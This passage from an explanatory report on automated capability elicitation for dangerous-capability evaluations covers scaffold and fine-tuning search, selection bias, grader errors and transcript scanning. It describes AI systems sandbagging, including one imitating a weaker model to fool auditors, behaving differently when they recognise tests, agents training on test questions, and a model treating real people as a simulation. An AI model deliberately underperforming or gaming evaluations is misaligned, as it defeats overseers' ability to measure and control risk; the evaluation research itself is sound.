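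The size of a gain also depends on how poor the baseline was. In *ClawsBench* (2026), six models completed 0% to 8% of simulated office tasks with a bare scaffold, and 39% to 63% with written skills and a general prompt. But 39% to 65% of the baseline runs ended within three steps because the models lacked basic information about what they could do. METR would call these failures spurious. An eliciting agent can produce an impressive gain by fixing them, but this only brings it to the point where a competent human would start.

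### Selecting among several attempts

The way of choosing among several attempts at a task can be improved too. Researchers usually measure the best possible case, called pass@k, which assumes perfect selection among k attempts. If c out of n runs succeeded, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in 12 runs, a single attempt works 25% of the time, but at least one of four attempts works 75% of the time.

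In Kim and colleagues' results, perfect selection among 64 attempts raised GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on the criminal charges tasks by at least 22 points without any change to the scaffold. With its original scaffold, the model solved 53% of the tasks within 64 attempts. Its single-attempt rate was 25 points lower than with the optimised scaffold. The optimised scaffold's single-attempt rate can't have exceeded its 64-attempt rate of 56%, so the original scaffold's single-attempt rate was at most 31%.

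In hacking challenges, where a flag confirms success, the eliciting agent mostly searches for the best way to divide its compute budget between the number of attempts and their length. In tests by Wei and colleagues, eight GPU-hours were enough for 33 attempts of up to 20 rounds each, or only five attempts of up to 50 rounds. They recommend that evaluators increase both the number and length of attempts until the score levels off, and that they show it has done so.

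Without a reliable check, a judge has to choose among the k attempts. The agent can try different judges, such as a majority vote or another model that compares the answers. If s is the chance that a judge picks a correct answer when there is at least one, the success rate is s × pass@k. In the example above, a judge with an s of 60% would give a success rate of 45%, which is better than the 25% from a single attempt but far below the 75% with a reliable check. For a laboratory protocol, s may be low and very hard to measure.

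For targets that lock out an attacker after a few failures, Wei and colleagues suggest measuring success on a single attempt, after whatever improvements the attacker could have made. This measure still counts gains from scaffold search and fine-tuning, but not from repeated attempts.

### Searching over fine-tuning data and settings

Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in ways that no prompt will. In Wei and colleagues' simplest version, the target model attempted each of the 54 development challenges once and then trained on its own 33 successful transcripts. The whole process took 7.1 GPU-hours. After five passes over this data, the model consistently beat the original model on the 36 held-out challenges, where the original again had a single-attempt baseline of 58%. This result is cleaner than the one for prompts because the model was trained and tested on different tasks.

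After ten training passes, the model did better on a single attempt at the development tasks, but its attempts became more alike, so it gained less from retries. An eliciting agent that selects settings by single-attempt score could therefore choose a model that performs worse for an attacker who can try many times.

An eliciting agent can also design the training. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a base model (one that has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions) and asked them to improve its score on a benchmark. The agents had internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and had to find data and choose methods on their own. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, coding, function calling (using software tools in a required format), creative writing and health advice, but none measured a dangerous capability.

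In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve the coding of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model that solved none of 20 trial problems. The agent found a public dataset, wrote a training program and added a filter to remove any test problems from the training data. Its first training job, on about 203,000 examples, ran out of time after almost six hours. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed an error caused by a missing file, and Gemma's score reached 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent started a last round with 30,000 examples, which raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's use of Opus cost $4.62.

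The best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) raised the average score of four small base models on seven benchmarks from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' official versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain may have come from teaching models to answer in the right format, since showing the base models a few worked examples, without training them, raised their average to 18.1%. The agents did best on narrow skills. One trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version, which also has to be good at many other things.

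A useful way to summarise such results is the share of the human gain that an agent recovers,

(agent's score − baseline) / (human score − baseline).

Opus 4.6 achieved 36% of the human gain. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer results for a single base model, Qwen3-4B, whose weighted score was 4.5% before training and 44.8% in its official version. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the base model's score to 36.5%, which is 79% of the human gain. The 36% and 79% figures are based on different sets of models, so they don't give a precise rate of progress, but the improvement within one year is large.

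Organising the work better also helps. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) surveys systems that keep a shared record of which data worked, or that split the job into planning, data preparation, training and testing. In most of the original runs, agents simply fine-tuned on worked examples and adjusted the data and settings. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage.

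It isn't clear how well this carries over to dangerous-capability evaluations. The models in *PostTrainBench* had at most about 4 billion parameters, and fine-tuning a frontier model costs far more. The agents could also download public training data, but such data is much scarcer for subjects like pathogen engineering. Frontier models have usually been trained extensively already, so the easy gains from teaching them to follow instructions are gone.

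### How automated search compares with human effort

People have found very large elicitation gaps by hand. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a Google team that raised one cyber test score from 5% to 100% with straightforward changes to the agent. Another team spent five weeks on InterCode CTF, the source of the hacking challenges used by Wei and colleagues, and reached 92% with GPT-4o. The original InterCode study had reported at most 40%. The automated searches took hours instead of weeks, but they used a different model and a reduced set of tasks, so their scores can't be fairly compared with those of the human teams.

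Petrov and Volkov of the nonprofit Palisade Research wanted to find such gaps by opening elicitation to anyone. In March 2025 they ran tracks for AI agents at two hacking competitions and offered $7,500 in prizes. At the smaller event, four of the seven agents solved 19 of 20 challenges. One came from a team that had spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, and another from a competitor who had spent 17 hours. A third was Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of challenge.

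At the larger event, which had 62 harder and more varied challenges, the 500-hour agent solved 20 and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five. About two-thirds of the challenges required interacting with outside machines, which Palisade's scaffold wasn't designed to do. A team working alone could have taken the five as a measure of the model's ability, but comparison with the other team's result made the scaffold's weakness obvious.

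The prize money is much less than the real cost, since 500 hours of development at $50 an hour would come to $25,000. Participation is also hard to predict. Palisade invited nine security start-ups and none took part, although one it hadn't invited did. Competitions work best for models that are already public, because a developer would have to give outsiders access to an unreleased one. They could be a good check on an automated search some months after a model's release.

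Controlled comparisons show that a scaffold's effect varies between models. Starace tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% with a scaffold that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. GPT-5.5's scores with its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 6 points. The planner-actor-rater scaffold helped the Claude models on harder tasks but made no clear difference to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

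The 28-point gap for Opus leaves out attempts that a software fault disrupted. If those count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple scaffold also had a different web tool and no text editor, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work. Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the results on the harder tasks went against this, so elicitation may not become less important as models improve.

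For frequent testing, it therefore makes sense to run a full search on each new model, then reuse the best scaffold on that model's later checkpoints with only a few rounds of adjustment. Trying at least one other scaffold in each routine test takes little extra effort and helps evaluators notice when the old one no longer suits the model.

### Choosing the eliciting agent and its effort

The eliciting agent must be able to find the improvements that a skilled person would find. Lee and colleagues think their method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved. In *PostTrainBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 9.9%, while several weaker agents did not improve the base models.

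The eliciting agent also needs a good scaffold of its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% on *PostTrainBench* with OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% with a general open-source one. Agents often gave up early. Rank and colleagues saw some stop after two or three of their ten hours, even though longer runs tended to score higher. Evaluators should set the loop to continue until it meets the stopping rule, even if the agent tries to stop sooner.

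Evaluators can calibrate the eliciting agent before relying on it. METR recommended first running the whole procedure on a reference model to see whether the score is reasonable. For an eliciting agent, this could mean giving it an older model with a crude scaffold and measuring how much of the improvement that people had achieved on that model it can recover. If people had raised the score from 40% to 90% and the agent raised it from 40% to 75%, it would have recovered 70% of their gain. The tasks should be private, because the agent may have learned published solutions in training.

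When the target is the newest and strongest model available, evaluators can use an older model as the eliciting agent or let the target elicit itself. Self-elicitation worked for Wei and colleagues, and an attacker with the model could do the same. A sandbagging model could sabotage the search as well as the test, though, so it is safer to try both an older model and the target as the eliciting agent and keep the better result.

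Searching over prompts, scaffolds and selection requires only being able to call the target model, read full transcripts and edit the scaffold. Fine-tuning requires the model's weights or a training service, which outside evaluators of a closed model can get only from its developer. Evaluators should use a version of the target with reduced safeguards, or the eliciting agent may spend its budget on the target's refusals. The eliciting agent may also refuse to work on dangerous tasks unless its own safeguards are relaxed. It should not be able to access the held-out tasks or change the scoring program, since some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on test questions.

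Evaluators can start matching the search to a threat actor by using AISI's criteria for distinguishing actors, which are their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the field and computing resources. Automated search makes elicitation skill matter less. Wei and colleagues point out that unsophisticated attackers could use their methods, because these rely on the model's own feedback rather than expertise. A novice with $36 and a ready-made eliciting agent may get further than an experienced attacker working by hand could a few years ago.

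To estimate what a novice could elicit, evaluators could therefore search over prompts, public scaffolds and repeated attempts, using an eliciting agent that anyone can buy and a budget of perhaps a few thousand dollars. For a well-funded criminal group, they could add a longer scaffold search, and fine-tuning if the group could get the weights or use a training service. For a state, they should use all four kinds of search and still set the threshold as conservatively as Goemans and colleagues recommend.

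## How automated elicitation can mislead

An automated search can overestimate a target model's capabilities by picking a prompt that scored well by chance, or underestimate them by missing an improvement that a skilled person would find.

### Choosing the luckiest prompt

Suppose an eliciting agent writes 50 equally good prompts and tries each of them once on 100 tasks. The target model's true pass rate is 30% with every prompt, but the measured scores vary by chance. The typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

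√(0.3 × 0.7 / 100) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

The program keeps the prompt with the highest score. If the 50 errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest will on average be about 2.25 standard errors, because 2.25 is the expected maximum of 50 draws from a standard normal distribution. The winning prompt will therefore appear to score about

30 + 2.25 × 4.6 ≈ 40%.

The search seems to have raised the score by ten points, but the model is no better with the prompt it selected than with any other. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of prompts and shrinks faster with the number of tasks. Trying 100 prompts would give an apparent score of about 41.5%, while using 400 tasks would bring the apparent score down to about 35%.

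The errors are rarely independent, because every prompt is tested on the same tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes noise due to the choice of tasks from noise in the model's answers. If the 100 tasks happen to be easy, all 50 scores rise together, which doesn't help any one prompt to win. If half of the variance is shared in this way, the independent part of the error is 3.2 points, and the winner appears to score about 37%. Half is realistic, because experiments in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) found that between 44% and 60% of the noise in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate.

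Prompts usually differ in quality as well as in luck. Let s be the standard deviation of their true pass rates, e the independent error and κ the expected maximum (2.25 for 50 prompts). In Hu and Tang's model, the winner's score is too high by an average of

κ × e² / √(s² + e²).

If s and e are both 4.6 points, the winner will appear to score about 45% when its true rate is about 37%. The search has found a real improvement of seven points, but it looks twice as large.

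Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where small language models rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' queries and solving maths problems. When a loop used the same 16 tasks throughout to choose between instructions, its final score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The problem was especially bad when the starting point was already good. When GEPA, the prompt optimiser described earlier, started from its own best program, its reported gains were 25 points on two sets of tasks, but the real gains were only 1.6 and 4.1 points. An evaluator who starts a search from a good hand-built scaffold faces much the same problem.

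A large gap between the development score and the held-out score indicates this error. Held-out tasks remove the bias because the program chooses a prompt before running them. The winning prompt's luck on the development tasks does not carry over to new ones, so in the example its expected held-out score is 30%. The bias can occur even if the target model learns nothing from the tasks. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains, it comes from selecting and evaluating on the same data.

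A held-out score is still noisy. When Hu and Tang rescored the first and last instructions on 64 held-out tasks, the average bias disappeared, but the typical error in a loop's gain fell only from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The bias also returns if evaluators use the held-out tasks to choose a finalist. If they run three equally good finalists on 100 held-out tasks and report the best score, they overstate that finalist's performance by up to four points.

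An evaluator may care more about the search as a whole than about one winning prompt, since an attacker could run the same search and get a different winner. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and proposes a way to report results after a search. Evaluators freeze a shortlist of prompts and repeatedly split a separate set of tasks in two. They use one part to weight the prompts and the other to score them, then average over the splits. With the weights used in the main experiments, a prompt that scores 40% counts only about 1.1 times as much as one that scores 30%, so the result is close to the average of the shortlist. That would be too low for a safety test, which should weight the best prompts much more heavily.

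Luck can also distort comparisons between models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that luck adds 0.9 points to the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task software engineering test. Across 14 benchmarks, the figure ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated effect of luck.

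### Extra attempts that look like a better scaffold

A search can also find tricks that work only on the development tasks, or benefit from making many attempts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They let three models try to improve their scaffolds on 45 of the tasks, chose the best scaffold on another ten, and measured it on the remaining 34. The average success rate was 63.2% both before and after. With only 34 test tasks, they could have missed a gain of a few points, but they saw no sign of the large improvements that a search can show on its development tasks.

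Repeated attempts with the original scaffold worked better than scaffold search for the same compute. With five attempts and a test program to confirm success, the models solved 82% of all the tasks using the original scaffold, compared with 79% when the attempts were spread over five rounds of search. Evaluators should therefore give the starting scaffold as many attempts as the search used and credit the search only with the improvement over that result.

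Scaffold search did much better on unfamiliar video games that give detailed feedback. With the same budget of actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5 on ARC-AGI-3 when it could revise its scaffold during the game and 43.3 when it could only revise its approach. A long network attack also gives an agent a lot of feedback, so the disappointing results on Terminal-Bench don't show that scaffold search is useless for cyber evaluations.

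Choosing the best attempt is still legitimate if an attacker could make the same number of attempts and recognise the one that worked. In the Terminal-Bench results, much of the gain from repeated attempts depended on recognising the successes. Five attempts raised the average by about 14 points when a test program picked out the successes, but by only about four when the model judged its own answers.

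### An eliciting agent that misses improvements

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) kept the target model fixed and changed only the eliciting agent. The target, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 29.7 on web research, office and general assistant tasks with a bare scaffold, and 47.5 with scaffolds that people had built for each kind of task. Nine models each tried to improve the bare scaffold, with up to 20 rounds and 48 hours. The target's score on held-out tasks then ranged from 35.9 with Gemma-4-31B as the eliciting agent to 46.3 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

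Gemma recovered 35% of the gain from the human-built scaffold, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 93%. An evaluator who had only Gemma could easily have mistaken Gemma's failure for a limit of the target model. Even the best agents did badly on office work, where the bare scaffold scored 38.4, the best automated one 41.7 and the human-built one 43.9. A good overall result can hide a weakness in one area, which matters if the hazardous tasks are in that area.

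Most of the agents stopped before using their 20 rounds, often because they proposed invalid code or kept repeating themselves. When Huang and colleagues varied the budget for two of the agents, scores were still rising between 36 and 48 hours. However, Kimi K2.7 Code used its whole budget and reached only 38.7, so using the full budget does not guarantee success. Each agent had only one run in the main comparison, so small differences between them mean little.

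The clearest sign of under-elicitation is that a different agent, a longer search or a person quickly improves on the result. Evaluators can check for this routinely by running two unrelated eliciting agents and keeping the better held-out score for each area of risk, adjusted for the bias from picking the higher of two scores. An expert could also spend a day on the worst area every few months.

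Evaluators should check separately for refusals, because an eliciting agent may openly decline hazardous work or offer only vague suggestions. They can prepare two sets of development tasks of similar difficulty, one hazardous and one harmless, such as exploiting flaws in programs and repairing them. They can then compare how much of the improvement from human elicitation the agent achieves on each set. If it does far worse on the hazardous set, they should relax its safeguards or replace it.

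An agent that shares the target's blind spots may overlook the target's repeated mistakes. In the Terminal-Bench experiments, where each model revised its own scaffold, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7% when it had to rely on its own judgement instead of test results. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to noisy self-generated feedback, which a program that scores every change would avoid.

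### Separating the agent's progress from the target's

A better eliciting agent raises the measured score even if the target model hasn't changed. In *Evo-Bench*, replacing Gemma with GPT-5.6 Sol would have added more than ten points. If evaluators upgrade their agent every quarter, a chart of their scores will reflect improvements in the agent as well as in the models they test.

They can separate the two by keeping an old eliciting agent unchanged and running it beside the current one. The table gives an example with invented scores.

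| | Frozen agent | Current agent |
|---|---|---|
| Last quarter's target | 30% | 39% |
| This quarter's target | 38% | 50% |

Evaluators who always use their latest agent would report a rise from 30% to 50%. Testing both targets with the frozen agent shows that the change of target accounts for eight of those 20 points and better elicitation for the other 12. When both targets are tested with the current agent, the change of target accounts for 11 points, because here the new target benefits more from good elicitation. Retesting the old target also shows whether its earlier safety assessment still holds.

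Evaluators should base decisions about a capability threshold on the highest credible score, which will usually come from the current agent. They should use the frozen agent to measure the trend.

Freezing an agent means fixing its model, scaffold, instructions and search budget. An open-weight model is the safest choice, because a company can withdraw a closed one. This choice lowers quality, since the better of the two open-weight agents in *Evo-Bench*, Qwen3.6-27B, recovered only 54% of the human gain. A frozen agent will also become outdated as targets gain new tools and ways of working. Evaluators can then choose a successor and run both agents for one quarter to join the two series of scores.

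The differences in such a table are small compared with the noise. For a test with 164 questions and success rates near 50%, Wang calculates that two scores must differ by about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question and averaging over many answers to each question reduces the required difference to between two and four points. Evaluators should therefore run all four combinations of agent and target several times on the same held-out tasks. The search also depends on chance, so they should run more than one search for each combination if the budget allows.

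### Hidden capabilities

A target model that is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, may score low on every prompt that an eliciting agent tries. To study this, researchers train a model to use a skill only when the prompt contains a password, then try to recover the skill without the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* found that training on a few good demonstrations was often sufficient to recover the skill.

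 In these 2024 experiments, reinforcement learning often worked too when researchers could judge the model's answers but had no demonstrations, though less reliably.

A method called circuit breaking hides a skill more deeply by training both the model's internal representations and its answers to change when the password is missing. Prompting still recovers the hidden skill on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction, and combining several prompting methods helps, but only further training recovers it on programming tasks. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both kinds of locked model and notes that writing the start of the model's answer for it partly restores the skill without training. An eliciting agent could easily add this to its search wherever the developer's interface allows it.

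AISI and its partners made sandbagging harder to detect by having two teams compete. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two that were sandbagging and three that were harmless but had quirks meant to mislead. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, and it classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

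Prompting was very unreliable. Many prompts, including apparently random ones, raised the harmless models' scores as much as the sandbaggers' scores or more. Automated transcript analysis also produced false positives. One sandbagger had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Failing to find a prompt that raises a model's score is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't sandbagging.

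Training on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbagging models' full performance on it, although Taylor and colleagues showed this for one of them only after the game. That model sandbagged only on hacking challenges, and training it on a different task did almost nothing. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either. It had worked in earlier studies, but those often used training data much closer to the test.

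These results support adding a short training stage to the elicitation loop, with at least one demonstration for each kind of dangerous task. But training isn't a good detector of sandbagging, because some harmless models improved by ten points or more. Training can also raise a model's score beyond the ability it was hiding. The model that sandbagged on hacking challenges gained about 35 points from training but only 13 from its password. Part of such a gain may be selection bias, since the blue team kept the stage of training that scored best on the evaluation itself.

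The red team directly trained these models to underperform. A real sandbagger might be harder to elicit, but it might also be easier to catch if it had to reason about its strategy in writing. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, so the success of training on one demonstration is encouraging but far from a guarantee that it would work on other models.

### Evaluation awareness

According to research that Taylor and colleagues review, frontier models could, by December 2025, recognise features of a test, behave differently when tested and imitate less capable systems. These abilities make strategic sandbagging possible, but they don't show that models sandbag on real dangerous-capability evaluations.

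Believing that it is being tested can also make a model more aggressive, as when Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a simulation during AISI's cyber incident. Evaluation awareness can therefore raise or lower a score.

Automated elicitation may itself add clues that the target model is being tested. An eliciting agent that works from scores could easily write a prompt that mentions a benchmark or a grader. Evaluators can search the highest-scoring prompts for such wording, then run some held-out tasks with and without the obvious signs of a test. If the scores differ, the higher one is the safer estimate of capability. Even if the scores match, the target may still have recognised both versions as tests.

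### When elicitation puts an upper bound on risk

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* discusses what evaluators must assume before they can treat the best score from a search as an upper bound instead of a lower one. These assumptions depend on whether the danger comes from people misusing the model or from the model itself.

In misuse evaluations, a red team represents the attackers, and its results set an upper limit on what attackers could do with the model if the team is at least as capable as they are. A hundred full-time contractors probably have more labour and skill than all the lone terrorists they represent, but no team can match everyone who will ever work on an openly released model. With automated elicitation, the comparison is between the developer's search and the attackers' search. A loop that tries 60 scaffolds may adequately represent one criminal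 group with the same tools, but not thousands of people who share what they find. Redwood Research recommends repeating the evaluation periodically, but this works only while the developer keeps control of the model and can respond to a worse result.

If the danger comes from the model itself, it might sandbag, performing poorly in the test and well once in use. Evaluators could argue that this is unlikely because the model can't work out how to do it, because its scores follow earlier trends, or because it fails hard tasks and passes easy ones as expected. The auditing games weaken the third argument, since a model that sandbags by imitating a real weaker model can have an ordinary pattern of failures. The first argument is also weaker than it was when Redwood Research thought models could barely reason in this way, because models have improved a good deal since.

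Evaluators who can't rule out sandbagging need to show that training would remove it, which depends on three assumptions:

- The model sandbags on the training tasks if it sandbags on the test tasks.
- Sandbagging earns a worse training score than honest effort.
- Training removes behaviour that earns a worse score.

One model in the auditing games sandbagged only on hacking challenges and kept doing so after training on other tasks, which is a clear counterexample to the first assumption. Randomly splitting a handful of dangerous tasks between training and testing doesn't solve this, because the only task a model sandbags on may end up in the test set.

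The second assumption fails when the model's own approach would work better than the one humans demonstrate. AI agents on RE-Bench, a test of AI research, checked their scores about eight times as often as human participants did. Training such an agent to copy a person could make it weaker. Reinforcement learning avoids this, but only if the model tries its best strategies during training and the graders can recognise good work.

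The third assumption has the best evidence, since a single demonstration was enough in the auditing games. But all of that evidence comes from models deliberately trained to underperform. A more capable model might interfere with its own training. Redwood Research also worries about more ordinary problems, such as having too few demonstrations.

Evaluators can test their own elicitation loop by locking a skill in an older model behind a password, running the loop without revealing the password, and comparing the best score it reaches with the model's unlocked score. If the unlocked model solves 60% of tasks and the loop gets only 35%, the loop isn't ready to support a safety claim. A good result would provide only limited reassurance, because nobody can build such a test for a capability that no one has yet elicited.

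### Whether an eliciting agent can be trusted with a related target

An eliciting agent from the same developer as the target, or the target itself, may be better than an outside model at finding prompts that work. *Evo-Bench* offers weak evidence of this. As an eliciting agent, GLM-5.2 outscored Qwen3.7-Max by 2.0 points when the target was DeepSeek's model and by 5.7 points when the target was GLM-5.2 itself. But Qwen3.7-Max did slightly worse than GLM-5.2 on a Qwen target. *Evo-Bench* ran only one search for each pair, so these differences could be chance.

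A related agent might also share the target's reasons for hiding a capability. Evaluators can reduce this risk by relying on what the agent produces instead of what it reports. If it produces a scaffold that solves 60% of the held-out tasks, they can run the scaffold to confirm the score, but they can't confirm a report that it found no way to improve the target without searching again. A related agent can therefore provide good evidence that a capability exists, but evaluators shouldn't rely on it alone to conclude that a capability is absent.

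Evaluators could check the agent's effort by hiding ten known faults, such as a truncated instruction or a missing tool, in the scaffolds for dangerous tasks and counting how many it repairs. If it repaired nine for a target model unrelated to it but only four for a related one, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time. An agent that recognised the planted faults could pass this check and still hold back elsewhere, so an unrelated agent should also search at least the tasks closest to a threshold.

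### Storing what a search produces

A successful search produces prompts, tools, models or scaffolds that others could use to repeat its result. The winning prompt may defeat a model's safeguards, a tool may automate part of an attack, and a fine-tuned model may have the dangerous skill and no safeguards. Scaffolds can also be useful well beyond the original target, as Lee and colleagues' mathematics scaffold was.

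Automation also increases the number of such items. An institute that tests ten models a month and tries 60 scaffolds on each would produce 600 scaffolds, most of which no person has read. It should treat all of them as hazardous until someone has reviewed them. This includes the rejected ones, because a scaffold that failed with one model may work with another.

Evaluators should keep these materials in an encrypted store separate from their ordinary code, give access only to named people and log each use. The eliciting agent should be able to write to the store during a search but not browse the results of earlier searches. The agent's working files need the same protection, since transcripts can contain complete attack methods. If the agent runs on another company's servers, that company receives the transcripts too. Evaluators should either agree with the company in advance on how long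 it may keep the transcripts and that it won't use them in training, or run an open-weight agent on their own machines.

Fine-tuned models need at least as much security as the original weights, and probably more for the most dangerous skills. Evaluators can delete the fine-tuned models once they have checked the final measurement. They should protect the training data and settings just as carefully, because anyone with access to the original model could use them to recreate the fine-tuned one.

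Deleting everything would prevent evaluators from repeating the test or comparing next quarter's model with this one. A reasonable compromise is to keep the frozen agent, the winning scaffold and the records needed to rerun the final measurement, and to set a deletion date for the rest. Before that date, evaluators should tell the developer about any prompt that defeats its safeguards. If a tool exploits an unknown flaw in real software, they should also tell the software's maker.

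## Grading answers and checking transcripts automatically

Elicitation and the final measurement both depend on a grader that marks which runs succeeded. If the grader makes mistakes, a search will favour scaffolds that exploit those mistakes, and the final score will be wrong even on held-out tasks.

### Exact checks, rubrics and expert grading

The most reliable grader is a program that compares the model's answer with a stored one, as in a capture-the-flag challenge. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time, but it can't show how the model got the flag.

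Many open-ended tasks, such as planning a laboratory experiment, have no single right answer, so evaluators have a language model grade the answers against a rubric. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which draws on practice at AISI, METR, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and elsewhere, recommends that the rubric define every level of the scale and include examples of what does and doesn't count. It also recommends that the grader explain its reasoning before giving a grade and cite the passages it relied on, because models sometimes claim that a text contains something it doesn't.

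A grader may also refuse to assess an answer, and it is probably most likely to refuse the most dangerous ones. If the pipeline counts ungraded answers as failures, it will understate the target model's capabilities where they are strongest, so a person should grade any answers the grader refuses.

Experts rarely have time to grade everything, but they can grade a sample, which shows how often the automated grader is wrong. They shouldn't see its grades beforehand. Where experts tend to disagree, at least two should grade each answer.

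### Correcting a score for grader errors

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it passes, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it fails. The success rate it reports is therefore

observed = true × sensitivity + (1 − true) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the real successes that the grader passes, and the second is the failures that it passes by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

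true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose an autograder with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 passes 12% of a model's answers. The true success rate is then (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 8.2%. If the autograder passes 5%, the corrected rate is zero, because it would wrongly pass 5% of the answers even if all of them were incorrect.

A grader that passes about 5% of failed runs and misses about 10% of successful ones can't confirm a rare dangerous success. In 400 runs by a model that always fails, it would pass about 20. If the model succeeded in 1% of runs, it would pass about 23, and chance alone easily produces a difference of three. A person can read the 20 or so runs that passed and remove the false passes, but this won't recover the real successes the grader missed.

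The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If experts identify 100 failures and the grader marks 95 of them correctly, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. An observed success rate of 12% then corresponds to a true rate between about 1% and 11%, even if the sensitivity is known exactly.

Evaluators can also correct an average score directly. They take the grader's average over all answers, then add the average difference between the experts' and the grader's scores on the answers that both graded. If the grader's average is 62% and the experts score six points lower on the shared sample, the corrected score is 56%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a software package that supports this type of correction, called prediction-powered inference, and reports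 no corrected statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen is a sensible minimum for an average but far too few when successes are rare, because a grader that made no mistakes on 15 real failures could still have a specificity as low as 0.82.

### When errors depend on the model or the answer

The formula assumes that the grader is equally accurate for every model, but language models used as graders can favour longer answers, or answers written by themselves or by similar models. Suppose two target models each succeed 20% of the time, and the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for both. If its specificity is 0.95 for the first model but only 0.85 for the second, which writes longer answers, the grader will report success rates of 22% for the first and 30% for the second, even though they are equally capable.

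AISI developed a statistical framework to measure such biases. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit a Bayesian generalised linear model, which predicts each score from properties of the grader and of the answer. For pass-or-fail scores, a simple version would be

log-odds of a pass = a + b × (target model) + c × (machine grader) + d × (length) + e × (machine grader × length).

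The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a pass and the chance of a fail. The coefficient c measures how lenient the machine is compared with people. If people pass 30% of answers and c is 0.4, the machine passes about 39% of them. The coefficient d captures any link between length and success that also appears in people's grades, such as more thorough answers being longer, while e captures the machine's own bias towards length. A similar term for each pairing of grader and target model would show whether the machine favours models related to it.

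The model estimates all these effects together and gives a range of plausible values for each. Evaluators can therefore compare target models and assess the grader in one analysis, instead of validating the grader first and then treating it as correct. They still need human grades for answers of varied lengths from every target model. If experts grade only short answers, evaluators can't tell from the data how the grader scores long ones.

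AISI's *Science of Evaluations* series also includes HiBayES, a framework for analysing evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models. The package for stopping runs early, described in the section on compute, also treats tasks as different but related. Such models help to avoid overconfidence. In a suite with 80 tasks and five runs of each, the 400 runs aren't independent, because a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. Treating them as independent would give a 50% score a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If half of the variation in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, the standard error for tasks of this kind is about 4.3 points.

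A hierarchical model also pulls extreme results from small samples toward the average. Suppose a suite's average success rate is 30%, and the variation between tasks gives this average the weight of ten attempts. A task the model solved in both of two attempts then gets an estimate of 42%, while one it solved in all 20 of 20 attempts gets 77%. This adjustment makes sense when averaging over many tasks, but an evaluator shouldn't use it to discount a single confirmed success at a dangerous task.

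### Building a scanner with Inspect Scout

Evaluators have to check the transcript to find out why a run succeeded or failed. AISI and Meridian Labs, a software developer, built the open-source tool Inspect Scout, which can analyse thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, evaluation awareness and attempts to use tools that aren't installed.

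Dubois and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent's scores were unexpectedly low, so the evaluators wanted to know whether something had gone wrong.

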